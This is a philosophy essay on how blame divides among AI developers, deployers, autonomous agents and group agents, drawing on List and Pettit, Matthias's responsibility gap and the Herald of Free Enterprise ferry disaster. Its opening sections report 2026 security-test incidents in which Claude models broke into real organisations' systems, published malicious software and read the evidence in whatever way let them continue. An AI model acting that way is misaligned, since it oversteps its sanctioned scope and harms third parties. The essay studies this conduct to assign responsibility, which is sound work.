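# Dividing moral responsibility between AI developers and autonomous agents: what group agency theory says

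## The parties to an AI harm and what it means to be responsible

When an AI system does harm, blame could fall on the company that built it, particular people inside that company, the business that deployed it, the system itself, or some larger whole that contains them. Philosophers have debated this since the early 2000s, mostly under the name "responsibility gap". Group agency theory is an older body of work that mainly concerns when an organisation, such as a company, court or state, counts as an agent in its own right, with beliefs, goals and actions distinct from those of its members, and when it can deserve blame. The two literatures overlap because companies and AI systems might both be agents without being people.

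### The 2026 test intrusions

Between July and September 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into the computer systems of real organisations during security tests. Anthropic gave its considered account in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model is given a made-up scenario and has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told each model in the prompt that it had no internet access. However, an outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environment, and a misconfiguration there left the internet open. Anthropic's first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), traces this to a misunderstanding between the two firms. Neither knew about the open connection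 until Anthropic reviewed its records in July.

The models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, where fifteen outside systems picked it up, while its written reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company and stopped when it worked out that the company was real. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties after it was unable to abort its task. The two victim organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

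Anthropic changed its mind about what had gone wrong. In July it thought the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had believed (arguably with reason) that they were in a simulation. In September it conceded that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed, and it now found two faults in the models themselves. One was biased reasoning, a habit of reading the evidence in whatever way favoured carrying on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. It found no goals beyond the task and no attempt at concealment, and it still called the configuration error the "proximate cause". (The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in August, in which, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes, the testers had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose.)

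Anthropic is the developer, the company that trains a model and decides to release it. Here it is also the deployer, the party that puts a model to work for its own purpose, because it ran the tests to find out what its models could do. In commerce, the developer and the deployer are usually different businesses. Irregular fits neither term well; it supplied the testing environment and helped run the tests. Claude Mythos 5 is a model, meaning the trained system itself. An AI agent is a model that has been given tools and a goal and runs over many steps with nobody approving each one. The agents in this case worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run.

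### Senses of "responsible"

Nearly everyone in this case is causally responsible for something, but that does little to show who is to blame. The intrusions would not have happened if the open connection, the prompt or the models had been missing. The victims' weak passwords also helped, yet nobody would blame the victims for the intrusions on that account.

Moral responsibility is narrower. To be morally responsible for an act is to be a fitting target of blame or praise for it, and blameworthiness is the negative side of this. Liability is a legal duty to pay or to suffer punishment, and it can exist without blameworthiness. Under strict liability, for instance, a company owes compensation for a harm even if the victim cannot prove that the company was at fault. Roles also carry duties, which exist before anything goes wrong. Whoever builds a sealed test environment has a duty to seal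 it, and whoever runs dangerous tests in someone else's environment presumably has a duty to check the seal. Having such a duty does not imply blame, but breaching it often makes a party that caused harm blameworthy.

Being responsible can also mean being the one at whose desk the buck stops, which is easy to confuse with deserving blame. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024), a survey of the field, takes this distinction from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Anthropic wrote in July that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in keeping with a "blameless postmortem culture". Anthropic thereby accepted that the buck stopped with it, which is useful because it settles who does the repairs. But a wholly innocent company could have written the same sentence, so the statement leaves open whether Anthropic did anything wrong.

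### The ordinary conditions of blame

We normally blame a person only if she meets three conditions. She must have moral capacity, meaning that she can form intentions and tell right from wrong. She must have known the relevant facts or been in a position to know them. And she must have had control, meaning that she could choose between alternatives and her choice made a difference. Philosophers divide up these conditions in various ways. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), for example, uses freedom from coercion and an understanding of one's intentions and their consequences. Ignorance excuses a person only when it is not her own fault, so a driver who missed a red light because he was reading a message is still to blame.

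Irregular did not know that the internet was open, so its responsibility depends on whether it should have known. According to Anthropic's July report, either company could have tested every route to the internet beforehand, watched the logs live, and read the transcripts more thoroughly. Irregular also chose the name of one fictional target, which happened to match the web address of a real business. It seems fairly clear that Irregular controlled the environment, but it had no control over how Anthropic trained the models, and Anthropic wrote the prompt.

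Anthropic had more control over what happened. It wrote a prompt that set no limits on where a model could search. It ran the models without the safeguards in its released products, which is standard practice in such tests because they are meant to measure what the model can do on its own. It had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on a few exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is blocked and giving up. Anthropic released the version without those exercises, which employees found much more usable. That version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the variation Anthropic was used to seeing between training runs. Anthropic is now "reasonably confident" that leaving the exercises out was a mistake, made on imperfect information.

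Anthropic's mistake looks worse in hindsight than it was. At the time, there was little evidence in favour of the exercises and some weak evidence that they made the model lazy. But Anthropic had already described milder forms of both biased reasoning and recklessness in the documents that accompany its models, so it knew about the type of behaviour, though not its severity. To judge fairly whether the mistake was blameworthy, we would need to compare Anthropic's decision with what a careful developer would have done with the same test results, and there is no settled standard for that yet.

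The discussion so far treats "Anthropic" as something that knows and decides. Group agency theory addresses whether a company has moral capacity of its own or whether its name is shorthand for a number of employees. The employees certainly have moral capacity, but they often lack the knowledge or control that responsibility also requires. For example, the person who preferred the more usable version of the model may have known nothing about the test environment, and the person who approved the test may have had no say in the training.

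The pattern for the model is almost the reverse. It had plenty of control in a thin sense, since it chose each step and could have stopped at any point, as the research model did. Its knowledge is harder to assess. Anthropic had told it something false, which would be a good excuse for a person, up to a point. But when Anthropic later showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run in isolation, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be likely signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labelled the evidence that way at only three points, about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model acknowledged the possibility more often but went ahead about as often as before. A person with that record would look wilfully blind. Whether that description fits Mythos 5 depends on whether it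 has the moral capacity we take for granted in a person, which is the condition most in doubt.

### The responsibility gap

Each candidate for blame has some excuse, and together the excuses may leave no one responsible. *The responsibility gap* (2004), by Andreas Matthias, makes the classic argument that this sometimes happens. It starts from the principle that it is unjust to hold people responsible for what they could not control. The principle causes no trouble with ordinary machines, because the manufacturer specifies in the operating manual what the machine will do, and this gives the operator control. If a candle burns your house down while you are using it normally, you are at fault, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is at fault, because no one expects a candle to explode.

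This arrangement fails for machines that learn. Matthias imagines an office tower's lift system that adapts to traffic by trial and error, and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The operator gave no command that caused this. The manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. The failure was not exactly a defect either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias concludes that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to take responsibility. Society must then either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility.

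Matthias's argument needs some adjustment to fit the 2026 incidents, because it relies on machines that keep learning after they leave the factory, whereas a model like Mythos 5 has mostly finished training before anyone gives it a task. But he also points out that nobody can read what a neural network has stored, and that an autonomous agent acts out of its maker's sight. Both are true of Claude. Behaviour can also drift within a single run. When Anthropic inserted a reminder to stay within the task immediately before a harmful step, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time; with three more of the model's own turns in between, it stopped 40% of the time. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) updates the argument along these lines. It argues that neither the developer nor the user can predict what an AI agent will do, and that the agent is not a legal person, so an AI agent may commit a crime for which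 no one is responsible.

For a definition, Da Silva turns to the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who holds that a responsibility gap exists if and only if three things are true:

1. a merely minimal agent does something, where a "merely minimal" agent is one that can form beliefs, decide and act but cannot bear moral responsibility;
2. no one is responsible for it; and
3. if a human person had done it, that person would be responsible.

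The requirement of an agent excludes storms and landslides, which also do harm that is nobody's fault but leave no responsibility gap. The comparison with a human explains why something seems to be missing. The comparison holds fairly clearly for Mythos 5. Anthropic itself remarked in July that the lengths the model went to would probably have made a human participant realize that this was no longer an exercise.

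The clause that no one is responsible is too strict for most real cases, in which somebody is responsible for something. Da Silva prefers to speak of a mismatch between the amount of responsibility we can properly assign and the amount the case seems to call for. With that change, a responsibility gap is a harm done by an agent that cannot be blamed, for which nobody else is fully responsible, though a person who did the same would be. This is a different problem from not knowing whom to blame. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes AI agents that outlive their owners, or whose owners hide behind shell companies. In such cases there may well be a culprit, but one who is hard to find. Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, would call that difficulty an epistemic gap, and thinks the usual concept of a responsibility gap is defective partly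 because it lacks such distinctions. In the 2026 incidents, we know who all the parties are.

### Why unpredictability may not excuse the maker

Matthias infers that nobody is responsible for an act because nobody could have predicted it, but this inference is weaker than it looks. A quarry owner who blasts too close to a village knows that windows will break, even if he can't predict which ones, and we blame him if he blasts anyway. He controls the risk, and recklessness is the unjustified taking of a known risk. Matthias partly recognises this in a footnote, where he allows that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but he sets the matter aside as "a different point". In another footnote he says that statistical knowledge of a machine's behaviour doesn't help in assigning responsibility, because it is no guarantee against errors. But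 blaming someone for recklessness requires that he knew the odds or should have known them, not that he had a guarantee.

A lack of complete control, on which *The AI Criminal Mastermind* relies, does not by itself remove anyone's responsibility either. Employers lack complete control over their employees, yet they can still be responsible for what their employees do. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* draws on the law on principals and their agents to argue that whoever delegates a task to an autonomous system stays responsible for what it foreseeably does, provided that nothing malicious is hidden in the model or its tools. Some philosophers go further and deny that there are any responsibility gaps. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, which suggests that he does not think manufacturers are free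 of responsibility.

Still, the reply from recklessness applies only to developers who were reckless, or at least careless. If a developer tests thoroughly, warns its customers and seals the environment properly, and the model still does something terrible, there is no unjustified risk to blame anyone for. Even a careless developer may deserve much less blame for a badly contained test than a human intruder would deserve for spending hours breaking into other people's systems. Some of the blame that the act seems to call for would then fall on no one.

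In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List counts something as an intentional agent if it has states representing how things are, states representing how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on the two together. By that test, a well-organised company can be an agent over and above its staff, and an AI system can be an agent too, but passing the test isn't enough to make either a moral agent. Anthropic may be an intentional agent in this sense, and Anthropic and Claude together may form another. This raises the question of whether there is a further agent to blame for a harm and, if so, how much blame is left for the other parties.

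## When an organisation is an agent in its own right

Much of the modern debate on group agency centres on the joint work of Christian List and Philip Pettit. They apply the same test to people, animals, robots and companies. An agent must have states that serve as its beliefs, states that serve as its goals, and the capacity to act on both. Even a thermostat arguably passes, since it registers the room's temperature, has a target temperature and turns on the heating when the room is too cold. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, accepts the example and replies that agents lie on a spectrum from the very simple to human beings.

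The conditions concern what an internal state does, so it doesn't matter what the state is made of. Suppose an AI company's safety team files a report that a model has passed its tests. If the company then schedules the release, briefs its customers and answers regulators on that basis, the report functions as a belief, and the company has that belief even if most employees have never read the report. List's *Three kinds of collective attitudes* gives the example of a country that acts on what its intelligence services know about matters most citizens have never thought about.

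An agent must also be reasonably coherent, and here List puts the burden of proof in different places for people and for groups. We presume that a human being is an agent, and only severe and persistent irrationality makes us give that up. Groups enjoy no such presumption. If a group's behaviour does not look like the pursuit of goals in the light of beliefs, the right conclusion is usually that there is no agent there, rather than an irrational one. (Ordinary lapses don't count against a group, because people have those too.)

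### Is talk of what a firm wants just shorthand?

People say that Microsoft wants higher profits, and the obvious objection is that this is a short way of saying that its managers, directors or shareholders want them. The philosopher Anthony Quinton took this view in 1975. He called such talk "plainly metaphorical": to say that the industrial working class is determined to resist anti-union laws is to say that all or most industrial workers are. List answers with an indispensability argument:

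- Premise 1: We cannot make sense of how certain organised collectives behave without treating them as intentional agents.
- Premise 2: If we cannot explain how something behaves without ascribing a certain property to it, we have a provisional justification for thinking that it really has that property.
- Conclusion: We have a provisional justification for thinking that these collectives really are intentional agents.

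The idea that we have reason to think something exists if we need it to explain phenomena comes from the philosophy of science. We think that gravity and electromagnetic fields exist, for example, because physicists need them to explain certain phenomena. The justification is provisional because a better theory might come along. As evidence that we need group agents in the same way, List points to economists, who model the firm as a rational profit-maximiser (a description that may fit firms better than it fits any human being), and to theorists of international relations, who modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game.

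The argument allows that many statements about groups are only shorthand for statements about their members. List grants that Quinton may be right about the working class, which is too amorphous to be an agent. "The company believes the network is sealed" can mean that most of the staff think so, that all of them think so and know that the others do, or that the company itself operates on that basis. Only the last reading requires a group agent. Most people at Anthropic presumably had no opinion in early 2026 about the network in its security tests. But the company ran those tests and wrote its prompts as if the network were sealed, so it seems fair to say that Anthropic believed it was sealed.

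The argument for group agents is weakest in its claim that we can't do without them. Roth (2014), in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, observes that inferring group minds from this claim requires a theory strong enough to overcome the widespread feeling that only individual brains have minds. Physics has theories that strong, with no serious rivals, but social science has many competing theories, including some that explain large social events by individuals pursuing their own ends. Anyone who finds group minds incredible can therefore start by denying that they exist and conclude that we must be able to explain firms without them.

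Roth finds a different argument in Pettit's work, which doesn't depend on the standing of any social theory. People who set up a group for a purpose need it to be consistent, or it will fail at that purpose. The members face this practical need themselves when they decide what to do. An AI company's staff could hardly do their jobs if the company's position on whether a model was safe changed with every meeting. Roth adds that anyone who makes this argument must also explain why it is rational for individual members to take part.

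### The discursive dilemma

That obligation is hardest to meet when most members reject the group's view. Suppose an AI company has a three-person release committee. Company policy is to release a model if, and only if, it has passed its safety tests and the arrangements for monitoring it in use are adequate. The members judge as follows.

| | Tests passed? | Monitoring adequate? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
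| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's views are consistent. B thinks the monitoring is too weak and C thinks the model failed its tests, so both oppose the release. But if the company adopts the majority view in every column, it holds that both conditions for release are met and that it should not release the model, which contradicts its own policy.

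Legal scholars first found this problem in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) showed that it can arise in any group that has to make connected judgments, and called it the discursive dilemma. The group may make those judgments at different meetings. In one of the paper's examples, a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and in September has to decide whether to cut other spending. A majority might oppose those spending cuts despite the two earlier votes.

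If the committee votes only on the release, the company holds the model back, but no reason for doing so has majority support. If the committee instead votes on the two conditions and lets the answer follow from them, the company releases a model that two of the three members think it should not release. List describes a three-judge court that must answer three questions in a contract case, where each judge answers "no" to a different one. All three judges think the defendant is not liable, but if they vote question by question, the court finds the defendant liable. In the same way, a release committee with three conditions could release a model that every member thinks it should not release.

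Under a policy like this, voting on the conditions is never more cautious than voting on the release itself. If a majority favours release, that same majority accepts every condition, so a vote on the conditions would also lead to release. But as the table shows, each condition can win a majority even when most members oppose release. A company that wants to err on the side of caution therefore has a reason to require a vote on the release itself, even if this makes its reasons somewhat less coherent.

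### The impossibility theorem

It is natural to hope that a cleverer voting rule would get rid of the problem. List and Pettit proved that none can, given some fairly modest demands. Take a group of at least two people who judge at least two separate claims, whether both claims are true, and whether it is false that both are true. Every member's judgments are complete (the member accepts each claim or its negation), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (the member also accepts whatever follows from the claims already accepted). Then no procedure gives the group judgments that are also complete, consistent and deductively closed while meeting these conditions:

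- Universal domain: the procedure works for every combination of judgments that such members could hold.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a claim depends only on the members' judgments on that claim, and it depends on them in the same way for every claim.

The release committee example shows why. Two members accept that the model passed its tests, two accept that the monitoring is adequate, and two (B and C) accept that the conditions are not both met. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters can matter, so the committee must accept all three claims or none. If it accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that both conditions are met. This implies that the model passed its tests, which the committee did not accept.

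The same argument works for any larger committee with an odd number of members. If we add people in pairs, one who thinks both conditions are met and one who thinks neither is, the three claims still have equal support. A committee with an even number of members can split equally on whether both conditions are met, and must then accept both answers or neither.

A group that wants coherent views therefore has to give something up. One option List and Pettit consider is to rely on the members' opinions converging. Suppose an odd number of members can be lined up from left to right so that, on every claim, the supporters all stand on one side and the opponents on the other. Majority voting is then safe, because it reproduces the opinions of the person in the middle, but no committee can count on its members lining up this way. Another option is to let one person decide. This guarantees coherence,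 but the company's view is then merely the chief executive's, and as Roth remarks about groups with a charismatic leader, nobody needs a group mind to explain what such a group does.

Another option is to let the group stay silent on some questions. With *k* claims on the agenda, a rule that accepts a claim only if more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the members support it will never produce a contradiction. The release committee has three members and three claims to judge, so each claim would need unanimous support. The members don't all agree on any of the claims, so the company would have no view on the tests, the monitoring or the release. List and Pettit think that a group like this would usually get nothing done. That objection is fair for a government but weaker for a release committee, which could treat silence as a refusal.

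The remaining option that List and Pettit think workable is to drop systematicity, so that the group votes on some claims and derives the others. The standard example is deciding by the premises. This requires members to agree on which claims are the premises, and they may not. B might feel surer that this model should stay in the building than about any test result, and want to reason backwards from that conclusion. But if a group can agree on its premises, it can do something that resembles reasoning of its own, and its members may not share the conclusions.

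### How a group's view depends on its members

A group can be an agent without having a mind separate from its members. List holds that a group's attitudes supervene on what its members think and do, which means that the group's attitudes cannot change without some change in what the members think or do. A person's mental states supervene on what happens in the brain in much the same way. However, the group's attitude on an issue does not depend only on its members' attitudes on that issue.

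Suppose the company decides by the premises, and C comes to agree with B that the tests went well but the monitoring is inadequate. A still supports the release, and B and C still oppose it. But now only A thinks the monitoring is adequate, so the company's decision switches from release to refusal. We therefore can't work out the company's decision from the members' votes on the release alone. We need their views on the whole set of connected questions, which is why List calls the dependence holistic. We also need to know the decision rule, since in the original case the same three people with the same opinions would have refused the release if they had voted on it directly.

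It is disputed whether this makes the company something over and above its members. List and Pettit argue that facts about a group agent are not readily reducible to facts about individuals, because the group must often believe what few of its members believe, and its beliefs on one question often depend on the members' attitudes to others. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that this inference is invalid. The objection seems to have some force in the committee example, since anyone who knows the votes and the rule can work out the company's decision in seconds. Nobody could do this in practice for a company of several thousand people, but that is a limit on us and not obviously a deep fact about companies. Still, a theory of responsibility may not require group agents to be irreducible in any deeper sense. It has to identify whose decision the release was, and it would be odd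 to say that it was B's or C's.

A more troublesome objection is that members can manipulate the procedure by voting insincerely. If B mainly wants to stop the release and knows how the others will vote, B can vote that the model failed its tests without believing it. A majority then finds that the model failed, and the company refuses the release. Most members wanted this outcome, and B's motives explain it best. If members usually behave like this, we don't need a group mind to explain what the company does. The company also ends up with an official record that the model failed its tests, although two of the three members think it passed.

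Members who try to steer the outcome are a serious problem in small committees, where members can predict one another, but less of a problem in a large organisation. An engineer who contributes one test result to a release process with dozens of inputs seldom knows enough to steer the outcome.

### Acting together without a further agent

In joint action, several agents act together without forming a further agent, as when two people carry a sofa downstairs. Michael Bratman explains this by the individuals' intentions. Each intends that they move the sofa together, their plans for doing so fit together, and all of this is common knowledge between them. Raimo Tuomela puts more weight on how people think when they act as members of a group, which he calls the "we-mode". Margaret Gilbert goes further and holds that people who act together form a "plural subject", which has the intention. List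 objects that on this view every joint action creates a new subject, even moving furniture, when ordinary attitudes that people openly share can explain the coordination just as well.

A good practical test of whether a group is an agent is what happens when its members disagree. If the sofa carriers can't agree about which way to turn on the landing, the joint action stalls. A company has a procedure for reaching a decision anyway, and that procedure can outlast everyone who now takes part in it. By this test, Anthropic and Irregular look like two agents acting together. They ran the 2026 security tests jointly, but they misunderstood each other about the network, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that they had a way to settle what they jointly believed.

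Philosophers who accept group agents differ about how to recognise one. Peter French, whose work List treats as the classic source on corporate responsibility, looks at a company's internal decision structure, which includes a chart of positions and their powers, and rules, usually found in company policy, for telling which decisions count as the company's. When an executive signs a release in the proper role and in line with policy, this structure lets us redescribe the signature as an act of the company. Deborah Tollefsen instead looks at how a group behaves, applying Daniel Dennett's idea that something is an agent if we can reliably predict and make sense of its behaviour by treating it as one.

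The approaches usually agree, but they can give different results, for example when a company has an immaculate release policy that its executives ignore. French's method identifies what would count as the company's decision, while Tollefsen's is better at exposing a decision structure that exists only on paper. List's conditions draw on both, since a group's behaviour has to fit the pattern of an agent and the way the group is organised has to explain how it does.

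### Pedestrians, strikers, a court and a firm

The pedestrians on a street at a given moment are clearly not a group agent. They have no structure for making decisions together, and ascribing goals to the crowd would not help us predict what it does. If they happen to converge and cause a stampede, there is no group agent behind it.

Strikers share an aim and coordinate, often very well, but List counts a strike as the action of the individual workers. The trade union that calls the strike, however, has the kind of organisation a group agent needs if it has a constitution, ballots and an executive that can commit it to a position.

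List counts courts as group agents, but evidence from the US Supreme Court casts doubt on this. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* examines how later judges treated the Court's decisions in discursive dilemmas. If the Court had a mind of its own, the premises it states should carry the same weight as precedent whether a minority or a majority of justices supported them. The study finds no gap between the Court's attitudes and those of its members. It also notes that in every known dilemma, lawyers took the Court's judgment to be the outcome that most justices preferred, and that such cases leave confusing precedents. Flanagan (2017) argues for a similar position, that group intentions follow from members' attitudes by a rule such as majority voting, so group agency is reducible to individual agency and, unlike individual agency, is not rational.

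This is good evidence that the Supreme Court does not repair its inconsistencies. It is weaker evidence against group agents in general, because the Court decides cases by counting votes on the outcome, and List and Pettit never claimed that majority voting would make a group coherent. A firm can choose a different procedure and write it into its policy.

That makes the firm the strongest of these candidates, though having a policy is not enough. If an AI company's executives release models regardless of what the release committee finds, the committee's findings are not the company's beliefs, because they don't guide anything the company does.

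## When a group agent can be blamed, and what its members still answer for

A cat that kills a bird acts on beliefs and goals, but it would be unreasonable to blame the cat. A company could likewise meet every condition for agency and still not be a fit target for blame. Anyone who blames companies therefore has to show that some of them have capacities that cats lack.

### Fitness to be held responsible

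Philip Pettit gave the most influential account of these capacities in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007). On his view, an agent is fit to be held responsible for a choice if it meets three conditions:

- Value relevance: the agent is autonomous and faces a choice in which it could do something good or bad.
- Value judgment: the agent has the understanding and the evidence it needs to judge how good or bad its options are.
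- Value sensitivity: the agent has the control it needs to choose on the basis of those judgments.

List adapted these conditions and by 2021 had arrived at the following version, which he treats as both necessary and sufficient:

- Moral agency: the agent can judge which of its choices are right or wrong, and can respond appropriately to those judgments.
- Knowledge: the agent has the information it needs to make those judgments, or reasonable access to it.
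- Control: the agent has the control it needs to choose between its options.

The two versions largely overlap, but Pettit's begins with the choice and List's with the agent. Pettit's condition of value judgment also combines the ability to tell right from wrong with possession of the facts. List separates them, which is useful for companies. An AI company that never received a crucial test result may have an excuse for one bad release, whereas a company with no means of weighing right and wrong isn't something we can blame for any release.

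Knowledge is the easiest condition for a company to meet because, as List points out, a corporation is at least as well placed as any single person to find out what its actions will do to others. He thinks control is harder and divides it into two requirements. The company must have had an alternative, as it does when its board considers a safer plan and rejects it. The company's own beliefs and goals must also have made the difference to what it did, which rules out acts that resemble a person's muscle spasm. If a disgruntled engineer leaks a model in defiance of company policy, the leak looks more like that kind of act than like something the company chose to do.

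### Being open to reasons

Moral agency is the condition people most often doubt. Pettit says a company needs "conversability", which means being open to challenge by reasons and able to answer with reasons. We can stop a river by damming it and a dog by training it, but we can't give either a reason to stop, and neither can justify what it did. List thinks we can give a well-organised company reasons, and that it can justify its actions. Many companies have compliance departments and ethics committees, which allow them to judge at the corporate level what is permissible and to act on that judgment.

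Having an ethics committee is, by itself, weak evidence that a company is conversable. If nobody has to read the committee's memos, however thoughtful, the company is no more conversable than it was before. The committee counts only if a good objection can change what the company does, and the change must come from the objection itself. A company that drops a plan only when its lawyers estimate the fine is responding to the fine. Anthropic's willingness to withdraw its first judgment of the 2026 intrusions, and to give its reasons, is a modest example of responsiveness to good objections.

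A sceptic could say that the company is borrowing all this from its staff, because it responds to moral reasons only when some person in it does. List grants that this may be so but thinks it doesn't matter, because different mechanisms can produce conversability, and in a company the mechanism happens to include people. This seems right, but it makes a company's moral agency fragile, because the company could lose it by dismissing a few people or moving them to where nobody listens to them.

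### The Herald of Free Enterprise

The standard example in this literature is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a British car ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987 with its bow doors open, flooded and capsized. According to Douglas in *Master or Servant*, 193 people died. The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The chief officer reported nothing to the captain, and the captain did not check.

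According to the UK P&I Club's *The Capsizing of the Herald of Free Enterprise*, the captain was following the same system as every captain of the ferry before him, and the company's senior captain had approved it. The company's standing orders did not mention opening or closing the doors. Its ferries had left port with doors open at least five times before. Management heard about some of these incidents, but nobody told the captains of the other ferries.

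Mr Justice Sheen, who led the official inquiry, concluded that the "disease of sloppiness" had infected the company from top to bottom. In the extract that Kean reprints, he found that the directors had not asked themselves what orders they should give for the safety of their ships. The Los Angeles Times' *North Sea Disaster Probe Cites Ferry Line’s ‘Sloppiness’* reported that he also named the captain, the first officer and the assistant bosun as sharing responsibility.

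Prosecutors then charged the company and seven individuals with manslaughter, but the trial collapsed in 1990 after 27 days. The charges alleged an "obvious" risk that the ferry would sail with its doors open and capsize, but the Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses* quotes the judge as saying, "It was not obvious to any of these people until it happened to them." He found too little evidence against the company and five of the individuals, and the prosecution dropped its case against the other two. The captain's lawyer pointed out that the company's procedures had proved safe on 60,000 crossings.

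List's explanation of the shortfall, that the law did not treat the company as a locus of responsibility, is slightly too simple. As Douglas notes, the court accepted that a corporation could commit manslaughter. But according to a legal commentator whom List quotes, the prosecution first had to find a guilty individual, so the organisation's sloppiness had no legal significance. Parliament has since changed the law.

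List's conditions support a different verdict on what the company knew, because the knowledge condition requires only reasonable access to the information. Reports of some of the earlier sailings had reached management, and a company with a competent system for handling such reports would have seen the danger. Perhaps no individual had connected those sailings with the omission in the standing orders and the lack of any check on the bridge. The company plausibly met the condition even if none of the seven defendants did.

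Moral agency is harder to establish, which is a problem for the theory. A company that never considers what safety requires may be unable to judge its own conduct. It would then be unfit to be held responsible, so companies could escape blame by being badly enough organised. List answers that such a company should never have been allowed to run a ferry. He thinks regulators should license powerful organisations in high-stakes settings only if they can show that they have procedures that make them fit to be held responsible.

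### The argument from a shortfall of blame

The ferry case suggests an argument for corporate responsibility:

1. An organised group sometimes does serious harm although its members are blameless, or only slightly to blame.
2. If a single person had done the same thing, that person would be seriously to blame.
3. So if only individuals can be responsible, less blame is available than the harm calls for.
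4. We should not accept such a shortfall.
5. So the group itself must be responsible.

Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, think that the idea of a shortfall in blame is confused. A bad outcome does not create a fixed amount of blame that someone has to bear, and whether anyone is to blame for it is a separate question. They note that Matthew Caulfield and William Laufer call it "topsy-turvy" to start from our wish to have someone to blame and end with a claim about what companies are. On this view, we should first find out what companies are, and then accept whatever follows about blame.

 

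This is a good reply to the argument as it stands, but careful defenders of corporate responsibility don't rely on that argument. List calls the inference a non sequitur, because it may be an unfortunate fact about morality that nobody is to blame for some harms. An unforeseeable stampede, for example, may involve no wrongdoing, and we shouldn't invent a culprit. He also reports a more careful version from the philosopher Hein Duijf, in which an apparent shortfall is a sign that something in our theory of responsibility needs revising. We could revise it by denying the shortfall, by judging individuals more strictly or by adding groups to the list of responsible agents, and we can't tell from the shortfall alone which revision is right. The case for blaming a company therefore depends on whether the company meets the conditions of fitness.

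### Does the company control what it does?

Bhargava and Velasquez think the case for blaming companies fails even if companies have beliefs, intentions and the other capacities that defenders ascribe to them. They first suppose that the members who carried out a bad act are to blame for it. The company can act only through its members, and they supplied the intentions behind the act, so the company had no way to refuse. Bhargava and Velasquez compare the company to a person who has to commit a crime because an evil neuroscientist has rewired his brain. They argue that we should excuse the company because we would excuse that person.

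The comparison is doubtful because the neuroscientist is an outsider who overrides his victim's way of making decisions, whereas members who follow the company's decision structure are its way of making decisions. List similarly argues that even if some part of your brain were an agent in its own right, your actions would still be yours.

List and Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) explains how a company and its employee can both be in control. When water boils in a sealed flask, the heat makes it nearly certain that some molecule will crack the glass, and one particular molecule does. Similarly, a company can organize itself so that someone will approve a risky release, while the manager who approves it controls whether she is the one to do so. The neuroscientist comparison works better for a company whose founder can overrule everyone, but in that case it seems right to blame mostly the founder.

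Bhargava and Velasquez reply that even when no member is to blame, we still have to show that the company did the bad thing, since it may only look that way. This is a fair demand, and we can partly meet it in the ferry case. The company ran a ferry service for years without any orders about the doors, and that was an act of the company, whereas the assistant bosun's sleeping through his duty was not.

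Lars Moen, in *Against Corporate Responsibility*, rejects the way defenders of corporate responsibility use the discursive dilemma. They argue that a group can act on a view that few or none of its members hold, so the members can't be fully responsible for the act and the group must be. Moen has argued elsewhere that treating groups as agents hides how members vote strategically to control them. A committee member who votes insincerely to block a release knows what the committee will do as a result, and she can answer for it. So a gap between the group's view and its members' views doesn't prove that the members aren't responsible. The objection is weaker where no member was controlling what the group did, which is roughly what Sheen found at the ferry company.

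### Blaming companies for the sake of the results

Pettit also argues that we should hold companies responsible because otherwise people will have an incentive to set up companies that do their dirty work, arranged so that no individual is fully to blame. Bhargava and Velasquez answer that anyone who sets up a company for that purpose is already to blame for doing so. Their answer covers deliberate schemes, but not a company that drifts into the same arrangement through years of reorganisation in which each step was innocent.

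Pettit also argues that blaming the company as a whole, and not just its managers, gives shareholders an incentive to put checks on the managers. The legal philosopher John Hasnas, whom Bhargava and Velasquez quote, agrees that this works but objects that it is collective punishment and therefore unjust. A cleaner who had nothing to do with the wrong can lose her job because the company was fined. The objection is stronger for the cleaner than for the shareholders, who accepted a share of the company's losses as well as its profits when they invested.

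A more basic problem is that a company doesn't deserve blame just because blaming it creates good incentives. Bhargava and Velasquez distinguish *being* responsible from being *held* responsible, which involves resentment, sanctions or punishment. Pettit's argument about incentives concerns the second. Strict liability, which requires no blame, would give shareholders much the same reason to supervise their managers.

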